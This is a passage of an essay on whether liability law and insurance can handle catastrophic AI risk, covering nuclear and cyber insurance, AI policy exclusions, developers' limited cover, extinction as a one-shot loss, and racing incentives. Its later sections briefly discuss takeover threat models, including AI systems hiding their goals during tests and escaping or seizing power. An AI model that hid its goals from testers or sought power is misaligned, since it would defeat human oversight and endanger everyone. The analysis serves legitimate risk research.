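These exclusions leave plenty of correlated risk inside the policies. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage involved no attack or war, but it stopped work at companies on several continents on the same morning. Insurers could afford their share because most companies recovered within days and their policies covered only part of the loss, but they might not have coped with a month-long outage.

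### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The nuclear industry offers some of the best evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's claim that insurers can regulate conduct. Trout describes how nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the owners. A company owned by the utilities insures their property and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

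The owners have good reason to accept this, because each must help pay for a large accident at any other plant, and an accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Sharing the cost equally weakens each owner's own incentive to prevent accidents, but it also gives the owners a reason to watch one another.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the insurance law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually behave this way. They argue that insurers often fail to control moral hazard or to coordinate with each other. Inspections are expensive. If an insurer pays for safety research, its competitors may use the results for free, and if it presses its customers to be safer, they may leave for a less demanding rival.

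Trout argues that these obstacles mostly disappear when a single insurer covers a whole industry and the law requires everyone in it to buy insurance. Nuclear liability insurance works this way, with one group, American Nuclear Insurers, writing every policy. He expects similar benefits if AI developers had to insure against catastrophes under the right kind of law. Even Abraham and Schwarcz are less doubtful about insurers owned by their policyholders.

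But the nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks, because government inspectors also watch these plants closely, and it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety is due to its insurers. The insurers had been inspecting reactors for more than two decades before Three Mile Island, and the utilities founded their institute only after that accident. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. American Nuclear Insurers would lose the same $500 million in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it saves nothing from measures that would only keep the first from becoming the second. Many precautions make both accidents less likely, so the insurer has some reason to pay for them, but it still undervalues them.

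Cyber insurance was a competitive and mostly voluntary market, so it tests the idea without the special features of nuclear power. Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw a discouraging lesson from it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). For years insurers judged customers largely by questionnaires, from which they could learn whether a company had a security measure but little about whether it worked. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that the lawyers who manage a company's response to a break-in often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a plaintiff might obtain the report. Insurers commonly chose those lawyers. Liability and insurance therefore kept from other companies some of the information that would have made them safer.

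The precautions that insurers began to demand after the ransom attacks are some evidence that insurers can improve safety. But insurers demanded them after they had started losing money, and security experts had been recommending the same measures for years. An insurer that learns from its claims can spread good practice after many small losses. It can help much less when the kind of accident that matters has not yet happened, unless it pays engineers to work out how one might happen, as the nuclear insurers did.

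### Does time make a risk insurable?

In 1955 the executives who studied nuclear insurance expected companies to offer more cover as they learned more about reactors. They did learn a good deal. By the end of 2018 American Nuclear Insurers and its predecessors had received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Yet after inflation, the cover that private insurers offered fell from roughly $690 million in 2025 dollars for each reactor in 1957 ($60 million at the time) to $500 million for each site in 2025. The law requires owners of large reactors to buy as much cover as insurers will sell, so a lack of demand is unlikely to explain the fall.

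Insurers now have good information about small nuclear claims, but they have no American example of a claim above $500 million. Having one would not give them more capital to pay claims or more reactors across which to spread the cost of the next accident.

Time has helped somewhat more with terrorism. Under the terms for 2003, the insurer in the example above would have paid about $1.8 billion of its $12 billion in claims, compared with $4 billion under the current terms. Congress raised insurers' share in stages, and they kept selling the cover. But they have supported each renewal of the government's promise, and the largest attacks are still too big for them to cover.

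Cyber insurance is the clearest case of insurers lacking data at first and gathering it over time. In 1997 they were mostly guessing when they priced an ordinary theft of customer records, but they can now price one reasonably well. If AI follows the same course, they should learn to price the errors of a customer-service chatbot within a decade or so, provided the technology doesn't change too fast for old claims to be a guide.

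More experience can also make insurers less willing to cover a risk. They included terrorism in their policies until they saw what it could cost, and Lloyd's tightened its rules on state-backed cyberattacks when the cyber insurance market was about 25 years old. In both cases, insurers had underestimated how many customers a single event could hit.

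## Will insurers cover AI, and why are they holding back?

Most business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent cover, and they are trying to spot it before the losses arrive. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

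### What have insurers excluded so far?

In July 2025 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel if they arise from generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes two narrower versions. One leaves injuries and property damage covered, and the other applies only to a company's products and finished work. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

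The words "arise out of" can make an exclusion broad. If a builder asked a chatbot for help with one design decision, and that decision contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim even if the builder did the rest of the job in the usual way. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further in policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a plaintiff's accusation that AI was involved might be enough for the insured company to lose its cover.

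Insurers have filed many of these exclusions with state regulators. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, and none from before mid-2025. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that 2,369 of these were already in force, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number filed for general liability policies alone. Either way, the figure overstates how many insurers are involved, because a company that files the same form in 40 states presumably adds 40 records. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts just over 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026 and cites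 a news report that regulators approved more than 80% of such requests.

A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't add it to any policy. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically but told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were using them. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. Insurers have reason to hesitate, because a customer who uses AI every day may prefer a rival's policy without the exclusion. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* still predicts that exclusions will spread from general liability to most other kinds of business insurance.

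A widely used summary by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, makes the existing gaps in coverage look larger than they are. It compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But each kind of policy is meant to cover only some losses. For example, a cyber policy usually excludes bodily injury whether or not AI caused it, and the company's general liability policy may cover the victim's claim instead.

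### How much cover can an AI developer buy?

Companies that build AI models have a different problem from companies that use them, because their ordinary business insurance is small compared with the claims they might face. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, and CSIS puts the highest limits from specialist insurers at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Aon arranged roughly $300 million of cover for OpenAI against new AI risks, a 2025 figure that CSIS was still citing in 2026.

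| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit for model errors | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks, 2025 | up to $300 million |
| Loss at one company that Aon's head of cyber thinks insurers could absorb | $400–500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion |

OpenAI's insurance would have covered a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a reason to overstate demand because he sells AI insurance, but Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber, also thinks insurers lack the capacity to cover model providers.

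OpenAI has considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. A captive ensures that money is available to pay claims. But unless it buys reinsurance, the same shareholders still bear the loss, and no outside insurer has a reason to check how careful the company is.

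Anthropic itself described the shortage in the registration statement for its initial public offering, published on 26 October 2026. It told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, would have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure it (quoted in the National Law Review). It also said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

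This warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that sells shares has a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that about 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks. Anthropic warned investors about what might happen but didn't estimate how much cover insurers would sell. Still, the warning agrees with what Kalinich and Lewin-Smith say from the other side of the insurance market.

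The same document shows why a developer might manage without much insurance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the document's figures for Anthropic of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Anthropic could therefore pay the $20 billion judgment that Trout considered, although its ability to do so had looked doubtful in mid-2025. It has also promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, so others besides victims would have a claim on the money. But a $300 million policy would add only about 0.2% to its cash and short-term investments.

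### Can insurers discipline companies that don't need them?

CSIS argues that an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited for many businesses, and concludes that insurers have become the most important regulator of how Americans use AI. This may prove right for small contractors, who often have to show proof of insurance before anyone will hire them, but it seems premature while so few policies contain AI exclusions. It also doesn't fit the leading developers, who have kept building more capable models with hardly any cover for the largest accidents.

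The burden of an exclusion therefore falls mostly on the companies that use AI, and their contracts with AI developers add to it. Except for intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a customer that pays $50,000 a year loses $5 million because of a model's mistake, it can recover at most 1% of the loss from OpenAI, and perhaps nothing from its own insurer. This gives the customer a good reason to choose a safer model, at least where its own losses are concerned.

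Even a small policy can do some good, because an insurer that tests a model before covering it performs a kind of audit. Developers buy specialist policies partly to reassure investors and regulators. How much the testing improves safety depends on how good the tests are and whether the insurer checks for accidents that would cost far more than the policy pays.

### Which of the insurers' reasons come from AI being new?

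Insurers give four main reasons for holding back. They have little data on past losses, they can't see how the models work or how customers use them, one fault could affect thousands of customers at once, and the largest losses could exceed what the industry can pay.

Lack of data is the clearest example of a problem caused by AI's novelty. In October 2025 the Geneva Association judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk, and found that it failed three. CSIS's account of the results describes one of the three as the frequency of losses in one place and as their average size in another, but data on past claims would help with either. Losses so far vary enormously. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot invented a discount, while the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when fraudsters used AI to impersonate its executives.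 The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

Insurers also don't know how courts will treat AI. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from most claims over what their users post. It may not protect a chatbot's developer, because the developer's own system helps write the text. The Decoder reports that insurers also worry about enormous jury awards against young technology companies. Each judgment and each year of claims will remove some of this uncertainty, but they will reveal little about a catastrophe that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year.

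The second reason is opacity, which involves two problems. First, an insurer often doesn't know which models a customer uses, what for, or whether anyone checks the output. Insurers can mostly solve this by asking customers and verifying their answers. Beazley, a specialist insurer, now asks customers how they govern AI before it will cover them. Second, nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour. Mosaic, which insures some AI software, calls large language models "a black box" and won't cover them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Some AI policies exclude any system that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most of the models people now want to insure.

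An insurer can price a model's mistakes without being able to explain the model. Life insurers set premiums long before doctors understood most diseases, because they knew how many people died at each age. Munich Re sells cover for AI models even though it accepts that the best of them will sometimes be wrong. It needs to know the error rate, which it can estimate by testing the model before any accident has happened.

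Testing helps insurers price small losses much better than large ones. Suppose an insurer runs a model 10,000 times without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher. A customer that uses the model a million times a year might still have up to about 300 failures. If each costs $1,000, the expected loss is at most about $300,000 a year, and the insurer can set a price. If each could cost $1 billion, the insurer would need about three billion trials without a failure to be equally confident that the expected loss was below $1 million a year. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both. Part of the opacity problem should shrink as insurers gain experience, but the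 difficulty of testing for rare, large losses would remain even in a mature industry.

Insurers also face the risk of correlated losses, which has little to do with AI's novelty. Kalinich thinks they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent went wrong. He worries instead about a developer's mistake that causes a thousand or ten thousand losses at the same time. The total matters more than the number of claims, since a thousand claims of $500,000 each would cost the same $500 million as the single accident. But if a thousand customers of one model each had a $50 million policy and claimed in full, insurers would owe $50 billion, more than the September 11 attacks cost them.

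This would be less of a danger if customers used many different models, but the passage of time does not guarantee that they will. Industries often consolidate as they age, and the cost of training the best models favours a few rich companies. Having more developers might not solve the problem either, because similar models can share the same faults. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) also reports this danger. Chubb, another large insurer, covers certain AI incidents but excludes any event that could affect many customers at once, which leaves the correlated loss with its customers.

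The potential size of a loss is a separate problem from its novelty. Insurers can acquire the expertise in Anthropic's phrase "capacity or expertise", but capacity is the money that investors are prepared to risk on a single kind of loss. Sixty years of experience with nuclear reactors did not persuade investors to risk much more.

### Is AI just a new route to familiar losses?

Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, thinks the exclusions are a mistake. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes over what policies cover. If an insurer imposed the exclusions, Marsh would advise its clients to look for another insurer. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,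 Marsh CEO Says*).

This rests on the view that AI mostly causes familiar kinds of harm in new ways. Digi24 reports that Jaymin Kim, a specialist in new technologies at Marsh, holds this view. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a motor insurer already knows roughly what a broken leg costs and needs to learn only how often the car crashes. The law firm Jones Day similarly argues in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many AI losses fit existing policies. For example, if an AI hiring tool discriminates, the employer may be able to claim under its existing policy for discrimination suits. Studer also thinks AI will soon be so mixed into everything a business does that nobody will be able to separate the losses AI caused.

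These are good arguments about ordinary claims, and they weaken the case that insurers have no relevant data. They are much less reassuring about catastrophes. AI has led to few claims so far, but the same was true of terrorism in America before September 2001. Insurers also already refuse to cover some familiar losses. If an AI system caused a nuclear accident, or a government used one to cripple another country's power grid, the existing exclusions would apply.

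Marsh accepts that some AI risks may be new. In his letter, Studer mentioned "genuinely novel exposures" from AI systems that act and make decisions on their own. A few days later he was less sure, and said only that Marsh was open to the possibility of a risk that insurers had never considered.

Some insurers are selling cover for AI instead of excluding it. Besides Testudo, they include Armilla, which has support from Swiss Re and other large companies, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which a former Anthropic employee co-founded. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. This resembles the early years of cyber insurance, but standalone cyber policies already existed when Verisk's predecessors in the field began to exclude cyber losses, while contractors who lose AI cover have no equivalent from a state-licensed insurer. Some of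 the new AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so a customer could lose its protection by switching to a newer version.

Almost everyone in this debate has a financial interest in it. Brokers such as Marsh earn money by arranging insurance for clients, who want their policies to cover as much as possible. Insurers that exclude AI from their ordinary policies can charge separately for covering it. Specialist insurers benefit if businesses believe that their existing policies have gaps, and one of them, Armilla, helped write a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that warned of such gaps. The most quoted statistic, that American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, also comes from an interested party, Testudo. It may well be accurate, but it starts from a year when hardly anyone used generative AI. These interests don't make the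 claims false, and because the interests of brokers and insurers conflict, the points they agree on deserve more weight. One such point is that nobody will insure a leading developer for its largest possible losses.

### Would a bigger market mean that catastrophes are insurable?

The market for AI insurance will probably grow quickly. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But they mostly want cover for ordinary business risks, such as a chatbot that promises the wrong refund, a factory robot that injures a worker or a program that leaks customers' data.

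Insurers can earn a lot from such policies without covering a catastrophe. If 20,000 companies each paid $100,000 a year, insurers would collect $2 billion a year in premiums, even if every policy capped coverage at $50 million and excluded any failure that affected many customers at once. Under those terms, a developer that caused $100 billion of harm to outsiders would be no better insured than it is today, and its insurer would have no more reason to help prevent the accident.

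Total premiums are therefore a poor measure of whether insurers will cover catastrophic AI risk. Better evidence would be insurers offering a single developer several billion dollars of cover for harm to third parties, or dropping the exclusion for widespread failures while holding enough capital to pay for one.

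## What changes if nobody would be left to sue, pay or learn?

Even an insurer with unlimited money would be useless after an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to claim the money. Such an accident is a one-shot loss, meaning there is no later chance to compensate, punish or correct. Part of this problem already arises in ordinary disasters, when a bankrupt company leaves its victims unpaid, although pessimists often treat the lack of a later chance as the feature that puts AI beyond the reach of markets and courts.

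### What does extinction add to bankruptcy?

Leaving aside the owners' own lives for now, the company's incentive to prevent an accident is about the same whether or not the accident would cause extinction. In the example of the company with $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, the owners would lose $50 billion if the accident happened. They would lose the same amount if it killed everyone, since a company without customers or staff is worth nothing. A precaution that halved the chance would therefore save them an average of $25 million a year in both cases. Extinction is close to the limiting case of insolvency, in which the harm keeps growing while the company's stake stays the same.

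When a judgment bankrupts a company, the court takes the owners' money, but an extinction would destroy that money before any court could act. Higher damages or a switch to strict liability would therefore not change what the owners expect to lose from an extinction. A negligence rule would also lose its advantage of sparing careful companies, because a company that causes extinction loses everything however careful it was.

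American law would not count most of the harm. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) points out that a dead person's estate generally cannot recover damages for the death itself. The estate may be able to recover for any pain the person felt beforehand, and relatives for their own loss. If everyone died instantly, there would be no pain and no surviving relatives, so the damages would be zero.

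Insurance changes more. A bankrupt company's insurer still has to pay claims up to its policy limit, so it has some reason to prevent the accident. If the accident kills everyone, nobody files a claim. An insurer that cared only about claims would charge nothing to cover extinction and spend nothing to prevent it. The difference may not matter much in practice, since insurers would cover only a small part of a trillion-dollar loss even if people survived to file claims.

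Besides leaving nobody to sue or pay, extinction would leave nobody to learn from the disaster. Johns-Manville's bankruptcy left its victims with a few cents on the dollar, but everyone else could still learn from what asbestos had done. A collapse with scattered survivors would be almost as bad for learning, because they would have no courts, insurers or laboratories with which to act on the lesson.

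### What does having one chance mean?

Yudkowsky argues that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". They can study weak AI systems and survive their mistakes. But at some point, he argues, they will run a system able to kill everyone, and if they have given it the wrong goals, they will not get another attempt. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which safety ideas work.

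Having only one chance to get something right doesn't make failure likely. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try. If the water is poisoned, the drinker won't get to try again. People drink it anyway because it almost certainly isn't poisoned. Similarly, someone might do a small experiment near a supervolcano that could, in principle, set off an eruption and kill everyone. If all the evidence suggests that it won't, the fact that nobody could learn from a failure is not much of a reason to cancel the experiment.

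If a failure must never happen, developers have to avoid it with the first dangerous system and every later one, so there is more than one attempt.

Difficult technical projects can work the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. Engineers generally manage this by practising in safer settings that resemble the real one closely enough. AI developers can also learn from failures that leave people alive, for instance by catching a system that tries to seize power and fails. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that no safe test will resemble the dangerous situation closely enough. This could be true if an AI system deliberately hid its goals during tests, but the claim needs separate evidence, and so does the claim that smaller failures will come first.

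Carlsmith places the critical point at the moment when AI could first kill or disempower everyone if it tried. People are safe until then because AI lacks the ability, but afterwards they depend on its motives, and they may not notice the change. He doesn't think any single system has to reach this point, because no one AI could defeat everybody else if power and defences stay spread widely enough. It would be harder to stop many systems from gaining that ability together, since people will probably rely on some AI systems to guard against others.

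He also considers AI systems that seize power without coordinating. If one escapes six months before the next, people have time to contain the first and recover. There would then be a series of smaller losses instead of a single one, and each could lead to lawsuits, cancelled contracts and new rules before the next.

Whether a loss is one-shot also depends on whose point of view we take. If the bottled water is poisoned, the drinker dies and learns nothing, but a coroner can identify the poison and shops can withdraw the other bottles. Other people can likewise learn from a company's bankruptcy. An existential loss would also kill the people who could have learned from it.

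### Can an expected loss be infinite?

Nobody can learn from a one-shot loss afterwards, and it is also hard to estimate beforehand. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman uses climate change as his main example to argue that people never know the true parameters of the models they use to predict a disaster. They have to estimate them from limited data, which can't rule out extreme outcomes. Allowing for this uncertainty produces a fat tail, which means that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases.

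Suppose an activity has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion accident, and so on. Each size adds $10 million to the expected annual loss, so the total depends on the largest accident we include.

The company's own expected loss is much easier to calculate. If its owners can lose at most $100 billion, the first three sizes of accident each add $10 million to their expected loss. The trillion-dollar accident adds only $1 million, and all the larger ones together add about $0.1 million, for a total of roughly $31 million. This limit removes the fat tail from the company's losses, and other people bear the losses above it, which are the hardest to estimate.

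Money losses can't exceed the world's total wealth, so Weitzman's result also needs strong risk aversion, meaning that losing a dollar hurts much more when one is already poor. Under one standard formula, falling from a hundredth of today's income to a thousandth is ten times as bad as falling from a tenth to a hundredth. If each further fall is only ten times less likely than the one before, the expected harm has no limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it would mean that society should give up almost everything today for a little more safety in the future, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

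William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including both fat tails and strong risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). The risk aversion is harder to accept, because it implies that people would give up nearly all their money to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of total destitution, and hardly anybody behaves that way.

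Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and those ideas seem to survive Nordhaus's objection. If the probability of an accident falls slowly as its size increases, a large part of the expected harm may come from accidents nobody has ever seen, and any estimate of that harm will depend on guesses about how bad they could get. The problem isn't limited to new technologies, because a long record of small accidents doesn't remove it.

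### What could a court have done about a particle collider?

Courts have already received a case about the end of the world. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border between France and Switzerland, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it because they feared it might produce a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction and never considered whether the danger was real. Johnson's article examines what a judge could have done if the case had gone ahead.

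Damages would have been pointless, so the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, a court order to stop the project. American courts rarely issue one just because an activity seems careless, since nobody has been hurt yet and perhaps nobody will be. But there are exceptions. In 1946 an appeals court sided with a railway against a Kentucky coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto the tracks. The judges accepted that a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train, but wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

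Hardly any judge could check the calculations about black holes, though a judge can understand a landslide without being a geologist. Johnson thought that every expert witness would have a personal stake, fearing either for their career or for their life. Courts often ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but in this case a test that proved the critics right would also have destroyed the court.

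Learned Hand's formula didn't help either. If the loss of the Earth is infinite, Johnson puts the expected loss at zero when the probability is zero. When the probability is one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite, and no scientific discovery could justify the experiment. The main safety paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean zero or one in a trillion.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in law and economics, weighed the costs and benefits of an earlier collider on Long Island. He avoided an infinite cost by putting a price on extinction. Johnson reports that Posner valued each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future people, which gave $600 trillion. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster each year for ten years and found that the collider's costs exceeded its benefits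 by $100 million.

Johnson changed the value of a life to $35,000 and raised the research benefits from $250 million a year to $350 million. With those figures, the collider had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Posner had admitted plucking the $250 million "out of the air", so Johnson's $350 million was no worse.

Johnson also objected to Posner's value of $50,000 per life. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggest about $5 million. Posner chose the lower figure because he thought people would pay disproportionately little to avoid a tiny risk. Johnson replied that a death is just as bad however unlikely it was beforehand. At $5 million each, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them has an expected cost of $30 billion, far more than Posner's estimate of the benefits.

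Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind the safety argument rather than try to settle the physics. They could ask how new the theory was, how likely the scientists were to have made a mistake, and whether group loyalty or ambition had affected their judgement. The history of the collider debate gave some cause for concern. In 1999 the argument was that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider might. The next argument was that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading expert questioned that in 2004. By 2008 the case for safety relied partly on observations of dense stars called white dwarfs.

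Johnson takes a related point from the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford, that a calculated probability is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose experts calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times their figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

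The advantage of an injunction is that a court issues it before the loss. But it requires someone who knows about the danger, a court with power over the defendant, and a judge who will stop expensive work on uncertain evidence. The collider's opponents never got past the jurisdictional obstacles, so they never learned how a judge would weigh the evidence. An AI developer based in California would be easier to sue than an international laboratory with legal immunity in its host countries, but the evidence might be just as hard to judge.

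The physicists also had evidence that AI developers lack. Collisions similar to those in their machine had happened in nature many times before anyone built it, while nature offers no comparable test of a superhuman AI. Cosmic rays have been hitting stars at enormous energies for billions of years, and the stars are still there.

Engineered viruses are another example. People can learn from ordinary laboratory accidents. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory in her building, and within a few years governments had confined the world's known stocks to two laboratories. A worse virus might not leave time for this. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines AI systems inventing a virus ten times as deadly and virulent as smallpox. In later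 slides, Jones describes one whose symptoms take three weeks to appear, so it could spread widely before doctors noticed. Any survivors might be unable to act on the lesson, whether AI or human scientists had made the virus.

### Wouldn't the developers die too?

Extinction would kill a company's managers and their families too, which gives them a reason to be careful that insolvency does not.

To see how strong that reason is, suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has 10,000 insiders whose lives affect its decisions. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so the insiders' lives are worth $100 billion and the company's total stake is $1.1 trillion. At the same value per person, the lives of all 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. The table shows the value of halving the risk of extinction.

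| Risk before the precaution | Value to humanity | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $4 quadrillion | $55 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $400 trillion | $5.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 trillion | $550 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 trillion | $55 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $40 billion | $550,000 |

If the precaution costs $1 billion, the company would buy it only if the risk were above about 1 in 550. For humanity, it is worth buying at any risk above 1 in 40 million. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the company therefore refuses a precaution whose value to humanity is 4,000 times its cost. Whenever the risk falls between the two thresholds, managers who look after their own lives and their shareholders' money will still leave everyone else in too much danger.

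At a 10% risk, the company would gain $55 billion from a $1 billion precaution, so self-interest should lead it to act without pressure from a court. Whether it does depends on the risk its managers believe they face. A survey that Jones cites asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about existential risk, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and that one of his colleagues put the odds of extinction above 10%.

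But people who think the risk is high are less likely to want to run an AI company. Those who do run one have probably concluded that the danger is smaller, or that they can handle it better than their rivals. The self-preservation argument therefore depends on the beliefs of a group that may well be unusually optimistic. Boeing's managers seem to have been similarly overoptimistic about the 737 MAX.

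The $10 million figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At a 10% risk, the same valuation implies that each person would pay $1 million, which most people don't have. The figure is also American, and people in poorer countries can afford to spend much less on safety. Eighty quadrillion dollars is more than a hundred times the world's total wealth, so nobody could pay it.

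The company's refusal doesn't depend much on these choices. Even at Posner's $50,000 per life, halving a 1-in-10,000 risk is worth $20 billion to humanity, twenty times the cost of the precaution. The company would buy the precaution only if each of the 10,000 insiders valued their own life at about $1.9 billion. The calculation leaves out any concern managers have for other people. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it treats extinction as no worse than eight billion separate deaths. If extinction is worse than that, as many people think, the gap between the precaution's value to humanity and its value to the company is larger.

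### What if a rival is close behind?

Suppose the precaution also delayed the company's next model by six months and let rivals take a fifth of the company's $1 trillion value. The precaution would then cost the owners $201 billion. The company would refuse it even at a 10% risk, because it would gain only $55 billion from the precaution. It would gain even less if a rival would run the same risk anyway.

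*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level between zero and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and nothing if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is how much the team minds losing.

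The model therefore assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for any other team. The teams cut safety anyway. Suppose that none of them knows how skilled anybody is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety a little becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equally placed teams, that is only one case in *n*, so each team has less to lose by cutting safety when there are more teams. The two effects balance when

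*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| Number of teams | Losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Self-preservation doesn't stop the teams in the model from taking risks, because they also fear losing. If they didn't mind who won, they would take no risks. Trout's founders, who think the winner will decide humanity's future, would have a high *e*. Knowing more about skill can also increase the risk of disaster. For two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own skill.

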